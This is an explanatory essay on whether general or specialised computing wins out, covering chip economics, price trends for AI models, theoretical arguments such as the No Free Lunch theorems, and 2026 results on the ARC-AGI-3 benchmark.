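In the early 2000s, a specialised chip with about 80,000 potential sales had to be 100 times faster than a universal chip to pay off, and few applications allowed such a large speed-up. A decade later, a twofold speed-up was enough for a market of the same size. When universal chips get 48% faster each year, making a specialised chip 100 times faster instead of 10 times only halves the sales it needs, because universal chips make up the extra factor of ten in about six more years.

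### How far to trust the numbers

In the tenfold case at 8%, with only 27,000 buyers, each specialised chip would cost about $1,160, between eleven and twelve times as much as a universal chip. The comparison therefore covers more than 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps a chip. The conclusion can still hold over a more realistic lifetime if the buyer has a lot of work that several chips can share. Over eight years, $1,160 would buy nearly six universal chips running side by side, and their average combined performance would be about eight times that of a single chip at the start. The specialised chip would still be faster, at ten times. But a buyer with only enough work for one or two universal chips would have no use for it.

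The model also assumes that universal chips improve smoothly, as if a chip kept getting faster after somebody bought it. Thompson and Spanuth defend this by arguing that users constantly replace some of their computers. Oddly, in the twofold case at 48%, with a market of a million, the assumption makes a buyer indifferent between a $100 universal chip and a specialised chip that costs $80 and is twice as fast. If each universal chip instead keeps its original speed for four years and is then replaced, the break-even market falls from a million to about 350,000. The model therefore makes specialisation look harder than it was during the years of rapid progress.

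The official figure of 8% errs in the other direction, because the index understated progress. According to research by Byrne and colleagues, cited in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), makers had stopped cutting the prices of older chips when better ones came out, so an index that follows the price of each existing chip missed the improvement in new ones. On a standard speed test, universal processors still improved by 22% a year after 2005, down from 52%. If performance per dollar improved that fast, a tenfold speed-up would need about 74,000 chips, not 27,000. This is still less than half the number for 2000–2004, so the slowdown helped specialised chips on either measure, but by less than the published figures imply.

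The formula compares two ways of doing one known calculation. It has no term for the universal chip's ability to run something else next year, so Hawkins's argument about unforeseen problems is outside the model. Thompson and Spanuth do discuss a related difficulty, that even sophisticated companies cannot predict how much a new specialised chip would help them. Such companies more often try hardware that somebody else has already developed, as AI researchers did with GPUs.

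### The cost of rewriting software

A specialised chip usually needs new software as well. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting software costs $11 a line, assuming a programmer on an average American salary writes five lines an hour. For a program of 100,000 lines, this adds about $1 million to F, which hardly changes the result. Microsoft Office has about 45 million lines and would cost about $500 million to rewrite, if that were possible at all. Adding this to F in the tenfold case at 8% would raise the break-even market from 27,000 chips to about 470,000.

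The expense of rewriting software keeps many users on universal chips, but it also discourages those who leave from coming back. A company that has paid to rewrite its software for a specialised chip must pay again to return. Even if universal chips started improving quickly again, the company would not switch back until their advantage was large enough to cover the second rewrite. Both groups of users therefore tend to stay where they are for longer than the basic formula suggests. AI tools that rewrite code cheaply would weaken this effect in both directions.

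### When improvement slows

If universal processors improve more slowly, people replace them less often and some users move to specialised chips. The makers of universal processors then have less revenue to fund the next improvement, which slows progress further. Thompson and Spanuth call this the fragmenting cycle, because users who once shared the same improvements end up on separate technologies.

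They found signs of it in the 2010s. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their computers every five to six years instead of every four. Americans kept a smartphone for an average of 23 months in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. The cost of a leading-edge factory, including the development of new processes, was rising by about 13% a year while the chip market grew by 5%. Manufacturers made up the difference largely by taking the market share of competitors who gave up. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016, and one of those, GlobalFoundries, then announced it would not develop the next generation.

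Specialised chips are not worthwhile for every user. Databases are important enough to justify the cost of one, but they would gain little speed, partly because running their calculations in parallel can cause errors. If an account holds $125 and a computer checks two $100 withdrawals simultaneously, it could approve both. Climate scientists might gain a lot from a custom chip, but there are too few of them to pay for it. Cloud companies can help small users by developing a chip and renting it to all of them.

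Thompson and Spanuth also separate users who would have specialised anyway, such as Bitcoin miners, from those who switch only because universal chips are improving too slowly. The second group is worse off than if universal chips had kept improving. A growing market for specialised products can therefore result from slow progress in general-purpose ones.

The authors extended the trends in costs and sales and calculated that at some point between 2026 and 2032 the industry would be able to support only one leading-edge manufacturer. They offered this as proof that the trends could not continue, not as a forecast, and expected manufacturers to release new generations much more slowly. Many of the experts they interviewed for the working paper doubted that it would be worth making chips smaller than the 7-nanometre generation. The research firm Gartner expected large-scale production of the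 next generation, 5 nanometres, by 2026.

Manufacturers have moved faster than that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and 3-nanometre chips by the end of 2022. By the end of 2025, TSMC, Samsung and Intel had all begun producing an even smaller generation, so the industry had as many leading-edge manufacturers as in 2018. A monopoly could still develop before 2032. But the calculation assumed that the market would grow by at most 5% a year, and demand for AI has made that assumption look much too low. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes equipment other than chips, equalled about 15% of the whole chip industry's revenue in 2016.

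Most of that money came from specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth had expected such chips to use older manufacturing processes and so contribute little to the cost of new ones. Instead, companies that design AI chips became some of the best customers of the most advanced factories, which also make universal processors. Users can therefore split between chip designs and still pay for the same manufacturing improvements.

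### Applying the rule to AI models

We can apply the rule to AI by replacing the universal chip with the general model. λ is then the yearly growth in how much work of a given standard a dollar buys from general models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates something very close to this, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, so the researchers multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark. They then calculated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

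The cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, 11.7 on mathematics and 4.7 on software engineering. The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes no progress. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall rate as five to ten times a year. In the chip model, this puts λ between 400% and 900%, compared with a peak of 48% for processors.

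The table shows the result of putting these rates into Thompson and Spanuth's formula. This is a new calculation that neither group of researchers made. T is how long a firm keeps its specialist model, and the firm's total spending over that time is the same for either choice.

| Time before replacement | Break-even advantage if prices fall 5 times a year | If prices fall 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
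| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 years | 7.5 | 21.5 |

After two years, the general model will do 25 to 100 times as much work for the same money as it did at the start. A firm that keeps the same specialist model for those two years therefore needs one that initially does 7.5 to 21.5 times as much acceptable work as the general model. If the firm replaces its specialist every three months, an initial advantage of 20% to 40% is enough.

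These numbers apply only to work that general models can already do. If only a specialist model is accurate enough for a task, the price of a general model is irrelevant until that model is accurate enough too.

### Which price trend matters

The rate of decline varies greatly with the difficulty of the work. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At these rates, the break-even advantages over two years would be about 140 and 1.8. A cheap specialist for simple work, such as sorting emails by subject, might therefore stay competitive for years, while a specialist that competes with the best general models on price could lose its advantage within months.

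A firm that always wants the best available model does not benefit from this trend in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used many more tokens to reason through each problem. Falling prices help a general model displace a specialised one on cost when the required standard stays the same. If customers keep raising their standards, as a law firm might if its rivals used better models, the general model may become more expensive even as the price of last year's performance falls.

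Zhu's estimates are much lower. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year. In the formula, this gives a two-year break-even advantage of about 1.7. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones, so a customer who stayed with the same model saved very little.

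Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu estimates prices across the whole range of models, over a period that starts and ends later. The first study is more relevant to a firm that is ready to switch to whichever general model is cheapest. Zhu's figure is better for typical prices, but it is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When he removed six benchmarks that may have been in developers' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate of price decline fell sharply under two of his three statistical methods.

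Prices have also fallen in jumps. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. His data do not establish a decline in the price per completed task, which matters more to a customer than the price per token. They don't rule one out either, because he had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months. Zhu also mentions a study by Emberson and Roodman that found the cost of completing tasks had fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, but his data cannot test this.

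If the true rate were close to zero, the break-even advantage would be close to 1, and any specialist that did more work for the same total cost would be worth having. At the thirteenfold rate, a specialist kept for two years would need to start about 33 times ahead to break even. The evidence on prices therefore cannot settle premise 3 of Hawkins's argument, that a shared AI design will gain on dedicated ones.

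### Specialists that improve too

Thompson and Spanuth hold the specialised chip's performance constant because nobody can redesign a chip after manufacturing it. The owner of a specialist AI model can retrain it, and even without retraining, the model becomes cheaper to run as chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues put that saving at about 30% a year. If the specialist benefits from it too, the advantage it needs over two years falls from 7.5–21.5 to about 5–15.

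Fine-tuning makes a much bigger difference. When a developer releases a better general model, a firm can repeat its fine-tuning on that model and get the general improvement as well as its own. The formula should then use the rate at which the general model gains on the specialist, which could be far below the rate at which general models improve. If each new specialist were ahead of its base model by the same factor as the last, the general model would never catch up. Whether the advantage lasts across base models is an empirical question, because a better base model may already have learned what the fine-tuning used to add.

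Frequent replacement is expensive, because the firm has to recover the cost of each round of fine-tuning before the next. Suppose a firm would otherwise spend $40,000 a month on a general model, and each round of fine-tuning costs $60,000. If it replaces its specialist every three months, fine-tuning uses half of the $120,000 it would have spent on the general model. The specialist must then do about 2.5 to 2.7 times as much work per dollar of running costs as the general model, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times if fine-tuning were free. Keeping one specialist for two years would require an advantage of about 8 to 23 times, even though the firm would pay for fine-tuning only once. At these prices the firm should either keep updating its specialist or give it up.

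Fine-tuning also changes the feedback cycle. When a customer left Intel's processors for a rival design, Intel lost the sale. A firm that fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service still pays the developer, and so helps fund improvements to the general model. But if the firm starts from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, the developer may earn nothing. Firms that specialise open-weight models could therefore take customers away from general models while relying on others to fund new general models.

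## Theoretical arguments about general and specialised intelligence

Some researchers have argued about general and specialised AI from theory instead of prices, asking what any general system could or could not do. Both sides cite mathematical theorems. The proofs are sound, but they show less about real AI systems than either side tends to suggest.

### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained universality with a simple machine. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table describes the machine completely by giving the next position for every combination of current position and lever setting. A digital computer can reproduce the machine's behaviour by storing the table and looking up each step. The same method works for any machine that moves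 between a finite number of distinct states, if the computer has enough storage and speed.

Turing concluded that "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines" for different kinds of computation. His reservation about speed covers most of the reasons people buy specialised hardware. He regarded all digital computers as equivalent in a sense, including the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never finished, but he estimated that it would have been about 100 times slower than the computer then running at Manchester.

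Turing also noted that the computer needs a new program for each machine it imitates. The table for the wheel and lamp is easy to write down, but nobody can write a complete one for diagnosing pneumonia from a scan, so developers use machine learning. A theory of general AI also has to deal with learning, because a universal computer could run the best possible diagnostic program, but its universality does not help anyone find that program.

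### The No Free Lunch theorems

The theorems most often cited against general learning systems are ones David Wolpert published in the 1990s. One version concerns learning from examples. Another, published with William Macready in 1997, concerns optimisation, the search for the best of many options, such as the shortest delivery route. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Each method is scored only on the new options it tries. Wolpert's later review, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), compares this to scoring a learner only on examples it has not seen.

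The version for learning is easy to check with a small example. If three inputs are each labelled true (T) or false (F), there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. The table compares a rule that repeats the second label with a rule that predicts its opposite.

| First label | Second label | Third label | "Repeat the second" | "Reverse the second" |
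|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | Right | Wrong |
| T | T | F | Wrong | Right |
| T | F | T | Wrong | Right |
| T | F | F | Right | Wrong |
| F | T | T | Right | Wrong |
| F | T | F | Wrong | Right |
| F | F | T | Wrong | Right |
| F | F | F | Right | Wrong |

Both rules are right in exactly four cases, and so is every other rule. The eight rows form four pairs that differ only in the third label. A rule is given the same two labels in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one. The same reasoning applies with more inputs. If every labelling is equally likely, every learner averages 50% on examples it has not seen.

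Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a similar example in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The rules differ in which histories they predict well, but each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three and three mistakes in the remaining one.

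Developers often choose between models by testing each on data held back from training, a procedure known as cross-validation. Wolpert concluded that, on his average, choosing the model that did worst on the test would work just as well.

That average gives every labelling the same weight, so in the table the third label is a coin toss whatever the first two are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who pointed out that equal weighting describes a universe in which learning is impossible, where it is hardly surprising that all learners are equally good. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he never justified his own, and they see little reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all.

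A weaker result holds without any weighting. For every procedure that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. This follows because some labelling of the unseen examples contradicts the first procedure's predictions. A second procedure that always gives that labelling will be perfect there, although it may be useless elsewhere. Every learner therefore needs a bias, meaning an assumption that favours some patterns over others, and any bias will be wrong in some situations.

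This is weak support for specialised AI, because specialised learners, such as one built for proteins, also score 50% on Wolpert's average. A learner's success depends on how well its assumptions fit the problems it is actually used on, and one set of assumptions could fit a great many of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and the set of patterns the developer wants the method to consider. The same procedure can then work with different assumptions in each domain, much as a universal computer runs different programs. A general method can therefore be justified even if every trained model it produces is specialised.

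### Patterns that real problems share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program for a typical random sequence of that length is about as long as the sequence. Nearly all sequences are like the random one. At most one in 1,024 has a program that is 11 or more binary digits (bits) shorter than the sequence.

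Real data are much easier to compress, as Goldblum and colleagues demonstrated with trained neural networks. Storing a true-or-false label normally takes one bit. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a suitable code can store that label in about 0.15 bits. A million such labels would take about 150,000 bits, plus the space for the network itself. The researchers found large savings of this kind on several sets of photographs and on most of the data tables they tried. Such savings would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

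They also tested whether different domains share the same kind of structure. They took a convolutional network, which is designed to find patterns among neighbouring pixels in images, and gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks. Each row was turned into a small image with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, so the network's main assumption was wrong, but it still predicted well. A mathematical limit on its error, based on how simple its solution was, came close to its actual error. So a preference for simple patterns seems to explain most of its success. The test does not show that an image network predicts delays as well as a method designed for tables.

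Language models have the same bias towards simplicity. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, continued number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, where each term is (2 + i) × i, with i counting up from 0. The probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, with random weights, gave higher probability to repetitive sequences.

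Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real models, and that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can work in many domains. Their evidence is good enough to reject the claim that every problem needs its own learner. But a specialised system can combine the same preference for simplicity with assumptions that are true only in its own domain, and the theory does not show how much those extra assumptions help.

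Even where domains need different models, a general procedure might be able to choose them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a developer could pick the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With 99% probability, the chosen model's score on that test would be within 3.4 percentage points of its performance on new data. They admit that testing so many models would be impractical, but the calculation shows that choosing the right specialised model takes surprisingly little data in principle.

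### The 2026 case for specialisation

Goldfeder and Wyder, with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that researchers should stop treating generality as the goal of AI. They first argue that humans are not general, although many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use human ability as the standard.

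People find walking easy and chess difficult, while for computers it is the other way round. The authors argue that this is because humans evolved to walk but had no need to evolve an ability to play chess. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since he is much worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write.

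LeCun had already made this claim on a podcast, where he called general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Researchers use "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science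 and the Boeing 747.

That exchange took place in December 2025. Elon Musk joined in with "Demis is right", according to The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, and LeCun explained that he mainly objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis and Musk in their paper. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would make little difference if they were. They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are missing.

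Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak because it sets aside limits on time, memory and data, which are what the two sides disagree about. Universality is also a low standard, since even the microcontroller in a toaster is a universal computer apart from its small memory. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers are not fully universal because they can work with only a limited amount of text at once. A harness that lets a model write programs and run them on an ordinary computer largely removes this obstacle, but it does not make the model any better at deciding which program to write.

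Like Wolpert's average, this reply makes the mistake of counting all possible problems equally. Just 20 true-or-false inputs have about a million combinations, and the number of ways to label them all has more than 300,000 digits. Nearly all those labellings are patternless, and nobody needs a system that can reproduce them. Specialised systems cannot cover more than a tiny fraction of them either. A more useful measure of generality would be the share of worthwhile problems that a system can solve or learn to solve. Some researchers at the University of California San Diego use a standard of this kind. Erika Johnson reports that they argue general intelligence cannot require mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task.

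Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is more persuasive. Humans wrote the chess programs that beat them. General ability may be most valuable for noticing which specialised tools are worth building. If so, a world with very capable general AI could also contain many specialised systems.

### Limited resources and internal specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system has finite energy, so one that uses it on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over many. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the energy available for each approaches zero. They find the same trade-off in biology, where an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. This argument does not depend on whether human intelligence is general.

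This argument assumes that each skill needs a separate share of the budget, but learning one skill can help with another. Knowing Spanish makes Portuguese easier to learn, and a neural network that learns to recognise edges can use them to identify both cats and cars. Researchers call this positive transfer, and it can make a broad system better at each task than the division of the budget would suggest.

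Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, but point out that negative transfer also occurs. Two tasks may require opposite changes to the same weight, so an improvement in one makes the other worse. They may also compete for space in a network too small to store everything useful for both. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2017 review for these effects but do not say how large they are.

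The paper treats the design of some large models as an admission of this problem. In these models, a component called a router sends each piece of the input to a small subset of the weights, known as experts, so different inputs use different parts of the model. The paper argues that such models only seem general and achieve their best results through internal specialisation.

Specialisation inside a general model is poor evidence that separate specialist models will outcompete it. Routing does suggest that using every weight for every input is wasteful, but developers also have a simpler reason to use it. It lets them make a model much larger without a matching increase in the computation for each word. All the experts also belong to one model that a single company trains and sells, so customers in every field still pay for the same product and Hawkins's feedback cycle can still operate.

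The paper also cites proofs about planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the worst case, planning becomes intractable as the problem grows. A specialised planner can avoid this by relying on regularities in its domain. A warehouse delivery planner, for example, can assume that the shelves stay where they are. The proofs show that no planner should be expected to solve every planning problem quickly, but they do not rule out a general planner that learns where the shelves are and uses the same shortcut.

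### A general learner that specialises

The paper's own goal is more general than its title suggests. It proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It suggests measuring progress by how quickly such a system acquires new skills. The paper acknowledges that this is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, although he calls such an ability general and the paper objects to that word. It also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

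In May 2026 LeCun again emphasised learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, rather than accumulated knowledge or skills. Hawkins wants much the same from his universal machine, and Hassabis also defines generality by what a system could learn. So all three want a broad ability to learn, which is a form of generality in the method.

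Hawkins still disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about what happens after a system learns a skill. Hawkins's machine would keep adding skills to the same memory. Goldfeder and colleagues think that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry, and they expect the best systems to combine specialised modules. They also object to the field's concentration on one type of model, because they think research progresses fastest when people explore a variety of designs. But software is easy to copy, so a company could train one copy of an adaptable system on proteins and another on laundry, and sell both. Goldfeder and colleagues could call the copies specialists, while Hawkins could count them as two uses of a universal design.

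### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued for general methods. He observed that methods that keep improving with more computing power tend to outperform those that rely on human knowledge of a domain. In image recognition, for example, deep networks replaced hand-designed features. Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, then took over much of this work.

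Goldfeder and colleagues accept both Sutton's lesson and specialisation. They distinguish between needing domain knowledge and benefiting from domain focus. They expect that, as computing power grows, developers will need less knowledge about proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but they think the system will still do better if its data and training are all about proteins. On this view, Sutton's lesson is about the learning method and leaves open whether the trained model should be general.

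The distinction between focus and built-in knowledge is sound, but the main example does not separate them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had both a narrow task and an architecture adapted to that task, so its success could be due to focus, built-in knowledge or both. A cleaner test would be to train the same general architecture twice, once on proteins alone and once on proteins together with other subjects, and compare how well the two models predict proteins.

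### One brain circuit or many

Hawkins's confidence in a universal learner comes more from biology than from computer science. On The Jim Rutt Show, he credited the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that different regions of the neocortex do different jobs but have very similar circuits. Mountcastle proposed that the human neocortex grew large by repeating one basic unit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that the neocortex has about 150,000 columns and believes they all use the same basic algorithm for vision, touch, language and abstract thought.

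Hawkins's best evidence is that regions of the neocortex can change function. In blind people, parts that would normally process vision often process hearing or touch instead. He concedes that evolution has adjusted the common circuit in places. For example, the visual cortex of monkeys and humans contains extra machinery that dogs, cats and rats lack. He considers such differences secondary because those animals can still see. The programme's host, Jim Rutt, thought that most neuroscientists would accept Mountcastle's idea to some extent, but not the strong form that Hawkins defends.

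John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, took almost the opposite view in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He claimed that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, and therefore that there can be no master algorithm for intelligence. In his account, the brain contains many "idiot savants", evolved programs that each deal with one kind of problem, such as spatial relations, emotional expressions or the risk of infection. Together they cover far more problems than any one could, although some gaps always remain.

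Tooby recognises that combining the programs is itself a problem, because the brain has to work out when each one is helpful, translate between their different ways of storing information, and settle conflicts between them. He once climbed halfway up a cliff and found that his fear of falling interfered with his need to reach safety. An AI model with internal experts faces a similar problem, and its router is one attempt to solve it.

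Both men could be partly right, because they sometimes discuss different things. Hawkins's theory covers the neocortex, which he estimates is about 70% of the brain's volume. A fear of heights could depend largely on older structures in the other 30%. A uniform learning circuit can also acquire specialised knowledge, just as one training method can produce both a Go player and a translator. The evidence from blindness shows that visual regions are flexible, but not that they handle touch as well as the regions that normally do so.

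Tooby disagrees with Goldblum and colleagues about how much different problems have in common. Tooby thinks evolution produced small programs that work because each compresses the information in its own domain very efficiently. Goldblum and colleagues also explain learning by compression, but they find that the same preference for simple patterns is useful in many domains. Tooby states his iron law without measuring how much stupider a system becomes about one thing as it becomes more intelligent about another. Wolpert proved a strict trade-off, but only when all possible problems have equal weight.

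Neither theory of the brain would settle what engineers should build. Brains had to fit inside skulls, and evolution could keep only designs that helped animals leave descendants. Tooby himself notes that evolution has explored only a tiny part of the space of possible programs. If the neocortex does use one algorithm, that supports Hawkins by showing that such a design can work, but it does not show that the design would cost less or produce better results than a dedicated machine.

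### Why the size of transfer matters

Turing's proof of universality, Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem and the worst-case difficulty of planning are mathematical results, and none of them establishes how large an advantage specialised systems have on work that people want done. That advantage depends on how much training on one task helps or harms performance on others, which researchers have to measure.

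The outcome also depends on who pays. Goldfeder and colleagues compare a specialist with a general system that has the same resources. Hawkins expects a shared design to have more resources because customers from many fields pay for it. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose customers in each of ten fields can provide $10 million for training. A specialist in one field gets $10 million. A general model gets either the same amount or, if all ten groups pool their money, $100 million, split equally among the fields. The table shows the effective spending on each field after counting the benefit or harm from training on the other nine.

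| Effect on one field of a dollar spent on another | General model with $10 million | General model with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harm worth 5 cents | $0.55 million | $5.5 million |
| None | $1 million | $10 million |
| Benefit worth 20 cents | $2.8 million | $28 million |
| Benefit worth $1 | $10 million | $100 million |

With equal budgets, the general model matches the specialist's $10 million only if training on other fields is as useful as training on the field itself. Goldfeder and colleagues have this case in mind, and they are probably right about it when a field has plenty of its own data. With pooled budgets, the general model comes out ahead if transfer is even slightly positive and behind if it is negative. The feedback cycle therefore needs some positive transfer, but not necessarily much.

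In practice, transfer varies from one pair of tasks to another, so a model trained on Spanish might improve with added training on Portuguese but not on chess. Extra training also tends to bring diminishing returns, so $28 million of effective training may produce a model only slightly better than $10 million would. The general model may also be larger and cost more to run, in which case the specialised model could still be the better purchase for simple work.

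Positive transfer can also help fine-tuned specialists, because they inherit what the general model learned from other fields. High transfer is therefore a strong reason to start with general training, but a weaker reason to skip fine-tuning. To find out whether fine-tuning is worthwhile, a developer has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original general model on the same tasks and at the same total cost.

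## Tests on problems the system was not built for

Hawkins's argument from flexibility holds only if general systems can handle problems that nobody prepared them for, and if valuable work contains enough of those problems to matter. In 2026, general models improved very quickly on the best-known test of this ability, but there is much less evidence about how often paid work requires it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

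A program can become excellent at a task without being flexible if its developers give it enough practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two people who know no similar game reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after 5,000. By Chollet's definition, the quicker learner is more intelligent, although they now play equally well.

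Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Language models did poorly on the test for about five years, until developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

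The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that part of the later progress came from practice on similar puzzles. According to its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, repeating this millions of times. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on one puzzle used the test's scheme for matching numbers to colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

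### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

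One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer can press a key and see which cells move to find out which object the keys control and what blocks it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, an OpenAI model, played it in a set-up that let it write and run code. Astra began with a program that found routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and, after that, a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the grid, which would expose a wrong rule.

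ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI used, and squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops the AI at about five times the human number, where a success would score only 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third.

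ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores in 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on 55 unpublished games. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported ARC Prize's initial score of 0.25%.) If every game had five levels, an AI could score 0.50% by finishing only the tutorial level in about four games, as efficiently as a human.

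ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly this changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. In November GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. *Results* lists one score per model and gives the higher one for GPT-6 Astra, so the November scores probably also come from the providers' own memory systems.

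With OpenAI's memory system, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

Other general models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 2.82%. All of these models can be used for many unrelated tasks, so general training alone does not guarantee that a model can learn a new game.

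### The model and its harness

ARC Prize at first allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard, and one of its experiments shows why. It hired researchers to build harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0.0% with or without it. The strategy that people had built into the harness helped on the game it happened to fit and not on the other, which lends some support to Hawkins's claim that a dedicated design fails on problems its designers did not foresee.

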